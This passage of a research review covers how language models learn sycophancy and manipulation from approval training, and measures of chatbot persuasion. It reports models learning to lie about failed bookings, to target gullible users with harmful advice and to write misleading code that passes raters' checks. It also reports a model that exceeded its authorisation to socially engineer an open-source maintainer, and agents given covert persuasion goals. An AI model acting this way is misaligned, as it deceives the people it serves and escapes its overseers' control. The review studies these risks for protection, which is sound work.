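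The experiment asked people to install an app, which is a much smaller request than asking them to hand over their savings. The volunteers were mostly well-educated people from a university network who had agreed to chat every day and faced no obvious risk in saying yes. Real targets can stop replying at any time, and scammers who lose them in the first few days never get to make a request. On the other hand, real scammers have months to build trust and can choose people who are lonely.

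Criminal groups already use language models, but mainly to assist human workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. In the one division whose staffing the researchers mapped, 87% of about 300 people worked on first contact and building trust. Senior staff took over once a victim was ready to invest, and interviewees thought this last stage was too important to automate.

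## Manipulation that systems learn when trained on human approval

In the romance-scam experiment, researchers told the chatbot how to behave. But a chatbot rewarded for high user ratings can learn to flatter people without being told to. It can also learn to give false answers that users can't check, since these may be rated as highly as accurate ones. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the facts don't warrant it.

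Training raises the average probability that users approve of a response, but it doesn't measure how much good the response does them. The difference between approval and benefit matters most when users approve of different things.

In an invented example, a resistant user and a susceptible user each tell a chatbot that they want to gamble their savings. The chatbot can warn them or encourage them. The resistant user approves of a warning 80% of the time and of encouragement 30% of the time. The susceptible user approves of a warning 40% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. A warning does either user one unit of good, and encouragement does one unit of harm.

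| What the chatbot does | Approval, one user of each kind | Approval, 2% of users susceptible | Average benefit, 2% of users susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 60% | 79.2% | 1.00 |
| Encourages everyone | 60% | 31.2% | −1.00 |
| Warns the resistant, encourages the susceptible | 85% | 80.2% | 0.96 |

A system earns the most approval by treating susceptible users differently from others, even when susceptible users are rare. When they are rare, a company that looked only at averages would see a slightly more popular product that did almost as much good as before.

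### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn this strategy through training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

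Williams and colleagues built four settings. In therapy-style conversations, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved when the model encouraged it, so the model learned to do so. In the booking setting, the model's tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic. In political conversations, the model learned to endorse even extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

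At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation began with a short description of the user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that gameable users were gullible, so the model needed only some cue that correlated with their approval.

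Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both mostly failed. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The model did score better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

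Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were gameable. The tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, so reading that reasoning might not have exposed the problem.

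The researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, or how strongly. It does show that a system can learn to identify such people if they exist and the conversation contains some sign of who they are. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible that a small minority of real people would reward harmful advice, and in the simulation the system learned to target such users even when they were only 2% of the total.

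### What happened with real users

Meta ran a milder version of this training on the public. People can attach a heart to a reply from the company's chatbot, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

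The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

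Saying goodbye early exploits the timing of users' heart reactions, but it hardly manipulates the users. Real users have so far brought out much milder behaviour than simulated users did, and the rewards for helpfulness and safety probably explain part of the difference. But Han and colleagues reported overall averages and results by conversation type, not by how vulnerable the user was, so harmful treatment of a small group could have gone unnoticed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasing reply can easily differ from a useful one, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone was better off.

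*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, describes a similar problem. Users often give a thumbs-up for a concrete answer but not for a clarifying question. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. A program trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over useful questions and rewarded flattery. The team stopped training directly on these signals and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

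### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

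OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

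This is the clearest public case of users' approval diverging from their benefit in a widely used product. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so a version that pleased them too much passed it easily. The role of the thumbs-up reward is less certain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the shift. Changes to the chatbot's memory may also have contributed.

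### When raters can't check the answer

Companies also train models on the judgement of paid raters, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The raters score a model's answers, a second network learns to predict those scores, and the model learns to give answers with higher predicted scores. Raters lack time and make mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw output from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

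| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

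Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests but contained errors. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes these results. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward network was never given the stories. The model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward couldn't favour it, so training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded. Carroll, who had also worked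 on the study with simulated users, does not doubt the general risk.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with a newer model, full stories and a reward network that had access to them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. But they retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgements. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team said they had left the story out deliberately, arguing that real raters often lack the time to check a long text.

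The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does by default, and the original paper should have described these limits. But training did make wrong answers more persuasive to real people in the narrower situation the experiment tested, where neither the model nor the reward had access to the facts. The same could happen with medical or legal questions that raters can't easily check.

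### Does approval training cause most sycophancy?

Developers usually train a language model first to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to give answers people prefer. Many researchers have blamed the last stage for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had published a version from each stage.

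Three tests of sycophancy on each model gave nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. The scores before training were already at least 92% of the scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, the score for echoing users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later training stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check.

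However, these models learned from fixed collections of compared answers, not from live thumbs-ups, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's update. The example answers may also carry over some sycophancy from older models. OpenAI, for example, uses answers written by people and by existing models, which may themselves have been trained on approval.

People's preference for agreeable answers is also fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons. In the collection with the strongest pattern, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made moral or personal claims that the researchers' grading program classified as invalid, public voters on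 the website Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23 points. In another collection, annotators in five countries slightly favoured disagreement.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of the process, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose a flattering and a frank answer start out equally likely, and the flattering one scores 0.1 higher. Training raises the flattering answer's probability from 50% to 73% if β is 0.1, and to 99% if β is 0.02. Real training has imperfect rewards and stops earlier, which may be one reason Yang and colleagues found such small increases.

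Information about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, such agreement rose by about seven points on average across 14 models. The model in the therapy simulation used this kind of cue to single out gameable users, although the profile experiment involved no training.

### Wanting more while enjoying it less

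Ratings collected after a single conversation can't show how a person will feel weeks later. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute followed people for a month. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a continuing relationship, while the least was formal and distant. The researchers set the strength of this behaviour themselves, so the experiment tests how it affects people, not whether training produces it.

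In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the month, people became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version also ended up about six points more interested in future AI companionship.

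About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, about one more did. The warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

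The strongest setting put people off, while a moderate one produced the most appeal and attachment. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already a little over halfway to that moderate setting. Gausen (2025), also of the institute, argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that training on short-term preferences may select for features that appeal to people at first and harm them later.

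*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, using chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with others. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

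Short trials overstate how much people will go on enjoying a warm chatbot, but they can miss attachment, which takes time to grow. In a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, a single conversation had no measurable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. A month is short compared with years of use, and volunteers in a monitored study may differ from people who seek out a companion.

### Recommender systems and changing tastes

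A *recommender system*, the program that picks the next video or post, can raise its reward by changing what people want. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of varied videos but only 30% of conspiracy videos. After three conspiracy recommendations, the viewer's taste shifts, and they click on 80% of conspiracy videos from then on. Over ten recommendations, varied videos get five clicks on average, while conspiracy videos get 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5. A system that maximises only the next click would start with varied videos. One that plans ten steps ahead would start with conspiracy videos and accept fewer clicks at first, much as the selfish trustee gave money back in the early rounds.

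Williams and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as empirical evidence that recommender systems can develop such incentives. This evidence doesn't establish how often commercial systems shift people's tastes in this way, and tastes also change for other reasons. The month-long trial shows that using a product can make people want more of it, but the chatbot's behaviour was chosen by the researchers, not learned by a system trained for profit.

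A system that planned only one step ahead would not have the incentive in the example, but it also couldn't pursue useful long-term goals, such as teaching someone a language. A designer could instead penalise changes in taste, but would then have to decide which changes are bad, since a music service that introduces a listener to jazz also changes their taste. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

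### Changing what training rewards

The repeated story experiment suggests that one practical remedy is to give both the model and its judge the facts needed to check an answer. Honest answers can then receive more reward than persuasive ones. Wen and colleagues likewise found that a model rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often. This remedy works only when answers can be checked, which excludes much of the personal advice people seek from chatbots.

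For questions of opinion and advice, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend choosing raters more carefully and balancing the data, so that examples that call for correction don't mostly reward agreement. Yang and colleagues want developers to screen the earlier training data too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction to the reward that is optimal under its assumptions, but does not test it in training.

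Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A fond goodbye would then get no extra credit if the user still needed help. This should catch obvious tricks, but only if the helpfulness score is hard to manipulate. The filter in the booking simulation had the same weakness, catching the lie but letting through the subtler attempt to put people off.

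Developers could also ask users for ratings weeks later. In the month-long trial, the warm versions lost most of their advantage over time, so later ratings would probably reward warmth less. Han and colleagues suggest training on whether users keep coming back, but people may return to a chatbot because they have become attached to it, even if they enjoy it less.

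## How far conversational agents move people, and by what means

A chatbot trained on approval may learn to flatter or mislead, but the harm depends partly on whether people believe it or act on what it says. Researchers therefore measure both a model's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, and its *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to it. A chatbot that tries to make people feel guilty in every reply has a high propensity even if they all ignore it, while one that calmly recommends a bad product may have a low propensity and a high efficacy.

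A model can try to manipulate people without being instructed to. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in summer 2026 in which a model went beyond what the testers had authorised and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. We can learn almost nothing from a single attempt about how often such attempts succeed.

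Researchers often report persuasive effects as an *odds ratio*, which can make them sound larger than they are. Suppose 35% of people change their minds after reading some information cards and 65% do after talking to a chatbot. The odds are 35/65, or 0.54, in the first group and 65/35, or 1.86, in the second. The odds ratio is 3.4, although the share who changed their minds is less than twice as high in the second group.

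### Advice with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people take advice from GPT-4o on either purchases or emotional problems. Each person worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, each with one good option and three bad ones. The bad purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that had unnecessary features and was over budget, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The bad ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame. People rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

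The neutral agent was instructed to serve the user. The second agent's prompt gave it a hidden objective in the form of a score: 100 points for persuading the user to favor one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the good one. The model was not trained on these points. The third agent had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies to choose from.

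| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: odds of rating the promoted option above the best one, relative to neutral | 1 | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional problems: the same odds | 1 | 5.52 | 5.71 |
| Purchases: people who called the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: people who called the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

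The helpfulness ratings come from Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the final version, which appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. It reports shifts towards inferior options of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. In an earlier version by Sabour and colleagues, about 62% of people shifted towards a harmful purchase after talking to the agent with the hidden objective. For the neutral agent, the abstract gave 35.8% and the results section 28.3%. By either figure, a fair number of people shifted towards a harmful purchase even when the agent had no hidden objective, perhaps because of biases in the model.

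The added strategies made no clear difference. But with three agents and two kinds of decision, each group had only about 39 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Both manipulative agents, including the simpler one, also had the user's personality profile and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities before replying. The experiment therefore shows that a list of named tactics added little to an agent that was already looking for weak points, but not that a hidden goal alone would have worked as well.

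The decisions were hypothetical. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a later, stricter test, in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, so choosing the other was a mistake. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

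People may also fail to notice that advice has affected them. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants followed Claude's advice but only a small fraction acknowledged its role in their decision. Some people who follow advice would have made the same choice anyway, so the 86% figure doesn't measure how much the advice changed decisions. The low rate of acknowledgement is more useful because it suggests that asking users whether a chatbot influenced them would miss most of the influence. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, however, some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without prompting.

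### Counting manipulative techniques and measuring their effects

Google DeepMind measured propensity and efficacy together in March 2026, with methods it had already used in safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total.

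Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, or split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. A third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. One version of the model was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

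The cards make this a demanding comparison because they were one-sided too, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The percentages below follow from the researchers' published participant counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
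| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. People also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others. Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in caution about medical topics may be the reason. In every subject, opinions changed more readily than behaviour.

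To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search each reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (blaming or disparaging an outside group). The model told to manipulate used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

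The result was less clear in the other two subjects. Three of the eight comparisons favoured the model told to manipulate, and the largest gap was in people changing sides on health (55% against 41%). The researchers did not count techniques in those conversations, so emotional pressure may not explain the difference. The less effective version was forbidden to deceive, so false claims about a supplement could have helped the manipulative one.

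People changed their beliefs less often in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those containing othering or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. For example, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The counts are also uncertain. The language model that did the counting matched expert judgments on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Errors like these would make any real link between techniques and influence harder to detect. The rates in tests with simulated users were also more than twice as high, at 64.5% and 22.3%, so a developer who relied on simulated conversations could badly misjudge how often a model manipulates real people.

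Results differed between countries, especially between India and the UK and US. Indian participants were more willing to commit to some action on health and policy, though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and donate in the policy task, but more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. These tests pooled the people who read cards with those who talked to the model, so they show that the samples behaved differently in the experiment as a whole, not that the model influenced one nationality more than another.

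### What makes political arguments persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots concern political opinions. They were published in *Science* in December 2025, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises them. More than 76,000 people in the UK rated their agreement with one of 707 positions, talked to one of 19 models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The models used one of eight approaches, such as giving facts, telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values.

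Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, a larger gain than any other approach produced. For example, an 8-point shift in opinion would become a shift of about 10 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was.

*Personalisation*, tailoring the argument to what the model knows about the person, added less than one point. This figure covers only the extra tailoring, because every chatbot in the political experiments was already closed-loop, answering what the person had just written. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the reward-timing experiments, where programs gained about six points by reacting to each participant. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive,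 so the effect of personalisation isn't settled for every kind of message.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but training after the initial stage of learning from text mattered more. AISI researchers trained a small, openly available model on examples of persuasive conversations, and it matched or beat much larger ones. Two versions of one leading model, equal in size and released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Building a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't require the largest models, which weakens any safeguard that applies only to the companies that build them.

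The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made more of their claims false. AISI adds that false claims may not persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports on 42,300 people who discussed more than 700 political issues, apparently as part of the same research. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations shifted people's opinions by 9.4 points on average. A month later, roughly three or four points of that shift (36% to 42%) remained.

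### Contests with expert persuaders

Nine points is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could move people in the same ten minutes. Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders were inconclusive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found the two about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between studies.

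In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give the human persuaders every advantage. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems had instructions to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

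| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the AI's average.

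The coached debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and slowed it to about 92 seconds, its lead over these debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI still tied with people who had prepared for many hours, but its advantage over the best humans came from producing more text faster.

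The typed format suited the AI, because debaters normally speak and doorstep canvassers can use their faces and voices. These results apply to typed conversation, which is how most people use chatbots.

### From opinions to actions

In another part of the same research, which used text conversations, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. According to Faisal, the AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

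In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the arguments that change minds best also get people to act. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

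Supplying facts was the best way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, supplying information about the issue added 16.2 points, asking for small commitments before larger ones added 20.6, and helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. People who said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 across conditions in the first experiment, but learning had no detectable connection with signing.

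The researchers also found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence on its own, because with 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The information strategy's poor results are better evidence, and so is the difference in who responded. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

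Much of the effect on signing may come from spending several minutes on a cause and then getting the chance to help, since the comparison group in the petition experiments chatted about something unrelated. In DeepMind's policy studies, where the comparison group read one-sided cards, the model raised willingness to sign by only five to seven points. The comparison is rough because the petitions and procedures differed, but it suggests that a good leaflet could achieve part of what the chatbot did.

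A chatbot's personality seems to have little effect on how well it persuades people. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared chatbots that expressed different personalities while asking for donations. People gave more when the chatbot was pessimistic, but the effect was very small and only marginally significant.

### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Nearly all these participants were paid to read what the chatbot wrote, whereas a voter can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to influencing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage at all, since the choice of strategy made so little difference once they did.

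Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and finds no evidence of this. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion and adds that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill in mathematics or cybersecurity. The caution seems right, because a shift of a few points among people who happened to discuss an issue with a chatbot would be very hard to see in an election result. The lack of visible effects therefore rules out a dramatic change in public opinion but not a modest one.

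The argument is also weaker for advice than for campaigning. People already ask chatbots about purchases and personal problems and give the answers their full attention, so a company that gave its assistant a hidden objective would not have to find an audience. In this respect, the Sabour et al. and two-fund experiments are closer to ordinary use than the political ones, despite their artificial choices. In the romance-scam experiment, a week of texting before the request was another way to keep people listening.

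### Exploited weaknesses or many claims?

Most of the evidence suggests that conversational agents change political opinions through factual claims. Facts were more persuasive than stories and moral appeals, people who learned more changed their minds more, and fear and guilt were associated with less influence. How much the AI says explains its advantage over humans better than it explains its persuasiveness as a whole. When limited to short, slow messages, the AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, about 70% of what it achieved without limits, so most of its effect did not depend on overwhelming people.

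Advice with a hidden objective is different, because a sound and complete set of reasons would have led people to the better option. The agents must have succeeded by inventing advantages, leaving out drawbacks or relying on their users' confidence in them. Trust in a knowledgeable, friendly adviser becomes a weakness when someone other than the user sets the adviser's goal. An agent can exploit that trust without frightening or shaming anyone, so a safety filter that searched only for appeals to guilt and false urgency would probably pass a polite, well-organised recommendation of the wrong fund.

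Neither explanation accounts well for why people signed petitions. Information did not drive them to sign, and the techniques borrowed from psychology did better than information by only a few points.

A flood of claims may itself exploit limited attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation on the grounds that persuasion offers reasons a person can inspect and reject. In the contest with the debaters, a typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Six AI replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need more than seven minutes to read them, leaving less than seven to write six messages, so they could think about the AI's reasons but hardly check them.

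To see why this matters when accuracy falls, suppose a plain prompt produces ten claims, nine of them true, and a prompt for facts produces 20, of which 15 are true. The second prompt gives the reader six more true claims and four more false ones. If the reader can't tell true from false, all 20 claims help persuade the reader. The five false claims persuade only because nobody checks them, which fits the definition of exploiting a weakness. The 15 true claims would survive checking, though the model selected only facts that support one side.

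Making many claims can therefore inform people and exploit them at once, and the existing experiments don't show how much it does of each. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). This could be because they were less able to check the AI's claims, or because they had more to learn from true ones. The experiment by Fan and colleagues offers some support for the first explanation, since people in it trusted wrong answers most when the answers came with citations or statistics.

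In a direct test, two groups would read the same transcript, full of claims, but only one group would be told which claims were false. If both groups changed their opinions equally, the false claims would have contributed little, and the AI's influence would look more like ordinary argument. If the informed group changed their opinions much less, the influence would depend on people's inability to check the claims. A third group, also told which claims were false but given the main facts from the other side too, would show how much of the remaining effect came from leaving those facts out.

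## Using the same methods to protect people

Telling people which of a chatbot's claims are false could protect them as well as help researchers understand persuasion. Other tools from the earlier experiments can also help people. An auditor can fit a small network to someone's choices to look for signs of steering, and the search that finds misleading changes to an image can find helpful ones instead. Each tool could also help someone do harm.

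### Auditing a service through its users' choices

People can't see how an app times its rewards, but their own choices may show whether it is steering them. George and colleagues propose an audit based on this idea. They fitted four-unit networks to choices in a two-option task and a go/no-go task, with and without an adversary. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, similarly small networks, often with one to four units, predicted individual behaviour better than classical models did across eight animal and human datasets.

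A tiny network also makes it practical to study *fixed points*, the states a network settles into when the same input keeps repeating. The Q-learner from the worked example has a simple one for unrewarded choices. If it keeps choosing the target and getting nothing after its first reward, its chance of choosing the target again falls from 71% and settles at 50%, which means it has no preference. Researchers usually have to search for the fixed points of a trained network. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes doing this by starting a network in 20 different states and repeating one input until its activity stops changing.

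George and colleagues express their fixed points as log odds, where 0 means a 50% chance. For one of the two options, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under adversarial ones (p < 0.001). If positive numbers mean a preference for that option, a person who kept choosing it without reward would settle at a 44% chance of choosing it again in an ordinary session and 75% in an adversarial one. This fits how the original adversary worked, since its strategy depended on people continuing to choose the target between rewards.

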